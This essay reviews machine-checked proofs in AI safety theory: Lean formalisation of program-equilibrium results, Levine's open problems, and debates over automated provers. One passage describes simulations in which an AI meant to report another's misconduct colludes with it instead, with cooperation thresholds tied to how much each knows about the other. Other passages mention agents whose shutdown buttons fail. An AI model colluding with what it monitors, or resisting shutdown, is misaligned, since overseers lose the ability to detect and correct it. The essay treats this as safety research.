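In July 2026, while checking a list of open problems for Levine, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* then proved a version of the theorem in Lean. Humans wrote the definitions and statements, and AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean in about two months. Readers who trust Lean and an existing library of logic need to check only ten definitions. About 96,000 of the lines prove a fact about proof lengths that Critch had assumed in a stronger form.

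The project also solved an open problem about two programs, DupocBot and CupodBot. DupocBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The solution has three steps:

1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, and the reverse. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length.
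2. If we make the swap in both programs, they exchange roles and each action becomes its opposite. This is possible only if one program cooperates and the other defects.
3. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, because the system proves only true statements. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

Another result shows that a program called DIMCID defects against every opponent, provided that it can search through long enough proofs. This corrects a published example by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2022 that DIMCID would cooperate with a program that always cooperates. DIMCID defects if it can prove the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If DIMCID finds a proof of the sentence, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the sentence is true. Since a proof would make the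 sentence true, Löb's theorem implies that a proof exists. The formal "if" did not express the dependence between the players' choices that the program's description suggests.

The project determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs. The other nine depend on an unsolved question about how long certain proofs must be. An earlier project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, also indicates how much of this work AI can do. Its researchers wrote proofs for the 45 possible pairings of nine programs, and an AI pipeline then proved 40 of the results again on its own.

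These results are harder to apply to real AI systems. Cooperation can be dangerous if, for example, one AI is supposed to report another's misconduct but colludes with it instead. The researchers therefore simulated programs that have only partial information about each other. In one setting, when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. This suggests limiting what AI systems can learn about their supervisors, but the threshold comes from a set of eight simple programs, which the researchers acknowledge are still very different from language models.

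In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras tries to avoid the need to read code. Each agent makes a binding commitment through a wrapper, a layer of software between the agents. Lean can check the reasoning about what the agents then have an incentive to do. But the result holds only if every agent goes through the wrapper, so engineers would have to ensure that none could bypass it.

### Levine's open problems

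Levine's survey ends its technical sections with open problems for mathematicians who are new to AI safety. There are eight, which ask roughly the following:

- *Cooperation.* How long must the proofs that two programs can search be before the programs cooperate?
- *World models.* How many noisy observations of an agent's choices are enough to recover its causal model?
- *Finding concepts.* A network can store concepts as directions in the space of its internal activity. When does a common method for finding these directions succeed, and when does it merge concepts that often occur together?
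- *Readable networks.* How much performance must a small network give up to keep its concepts easy to separate?
- *Choice of algorithm.* Networks can learn the multiplication table of a group, a basic structure in algebra, in several ways. How likely is training to find each one?
- *Simplicity.* Are the solutions that singular learning theory counts as simplest also ones that people can read?
- *Learning in stages.* When a network's training error falls in steps, does a suitable measure of its complexity rise in steps?
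- *New situations.* If the coin in a simplified CoinRun is usually at the right-hand end, how likely is the network to learn "go right" instead of "go to the coin"?

The last problem, predicting which goal an agent will pursue when its training fits two, is the closest to a safety question. For linear policies, the simplest kind, a theorem already shows that the answer depends on how the designers encode the input, not on the network's random starting weights. For ordinary networks, the problem is open even with two neurons and a coin that never moves in training. A solution would be a real advance, but developers would still need evidence that large models behave the same way.

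AI also helped to choose the problems. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of problems in one night. Levine then had GPT-5.6 Sol check whether they were open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety, and started a public repository with those that passed. The *AI Safety Formalization Atlas*, maintained by Mario Brčić, collects machine-checked proofs relevant to AI safety and verdicts on proposed solutions. The proof checker can establish that a solution is correct, but whether a problem is relevant to safety is still a matter of judgement.

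### Will automated provers finish the research agendas?

Optimists expect theory to achieve more once proofs are easy to produce. In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a supporter of provably safe AI predicted that theorem provers would reach PhD level by 2026, and that this would "open the floodgates" to safety applications. The prediction about provers was right. Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda looks well suited to them, because it contains precise problems that few people have had time to work on. For instance, a prover might settle whether some of the agenda's idealised learners can run efficiently.

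The Manifund proposal lists Kosoy's work as research it might formalise, and suggests that large amounts of computing power could later solve the conjectures. But its author thinks that theoretical AI safety lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of "safe". The history of MIRI, which published the "Agent Foundations" agenda, partly supports this view. A commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* recalls that MIRI tried to divide alignment into problems for mathematicians, then mostly gave up on finishing its agenda in time. Faster proofs would have helped with the problems MIRI had already made precise, but many of the difficulties were in making problems precise.

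The pessimists are right about the present bottleneck, but fast automated proofs can make it easier to test definitions. Suppose someone defines a safe robot as one that breaks the vase in at most 1% of jobs. A prover could quickly show that a permanently switched-off robot meets this definition. Soares and colleagues had to work out for themselves that an agent with utility indifference might build machinery without a working shutdown button. A prover could search for many such cases. People would still have to decide which were unacceptable, and a definition might leave out something that matters even if the search found no problems.

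*July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that investment in formal methods, especially Lean, won't improve AI security unless people apply the tools to real security problems. ARIA dropped its plan to fund specialised machine learning because general-purpose models were improving so quickly, but its programme still needs people to write specifications.

### Proofs that nobody understands

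Mathematicians may want understanding more than proofs. In IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, 2018 Fields medalist Peter Scholze describes the goal of mathematical research as human understanding. On that view, solving a famous problem is only a proxy for that goal, and an AI could solve it without anyone understanding more.

This matters less for theorems that certify a system. If the definitions are right and the system meets the theorem's conditions, its users can rely on a machine-checked proof that nobody has read, just as they can rely on a correct computer calculation.

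Understanding matters much more when a theorem is meant to clarify an argument. The theorems about power-seeking were useful partly because people could see how the results depended on counting reward functions, and then dispute whether that was a sensible way to predict what training would produce. Knowing only that the theorems were true would have told them much less. The formalisation of programs that read code contains both kinds of proof. The argument about DupocBot takes three steps and shows why symmetry determines the outcome. Hardly anyone will learn much from reading all 96,000 lines about proof lengths, but they make the other results more secure.

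Provers could also help people understand a theorem by testing which conditions it needs. Thornley's main shutdown theorem has six conditions, which can be kept or dropped in 64 combinations. A prover could look for a proof or a counterexample for each combination. Researchers could use the results to see which conditions deserve the most scrutiny, although a failed search would not prove that a condition was necessary.

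The harm to research may be harder to avoid. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has developed. Mathematicians may respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves. Levine hopes that the open problems will bring more mathematicians into AI safety. If AI systems solve them first, the field will gain the answers but may lose some of the people who would have learned to judge its definitions by working on those problems.
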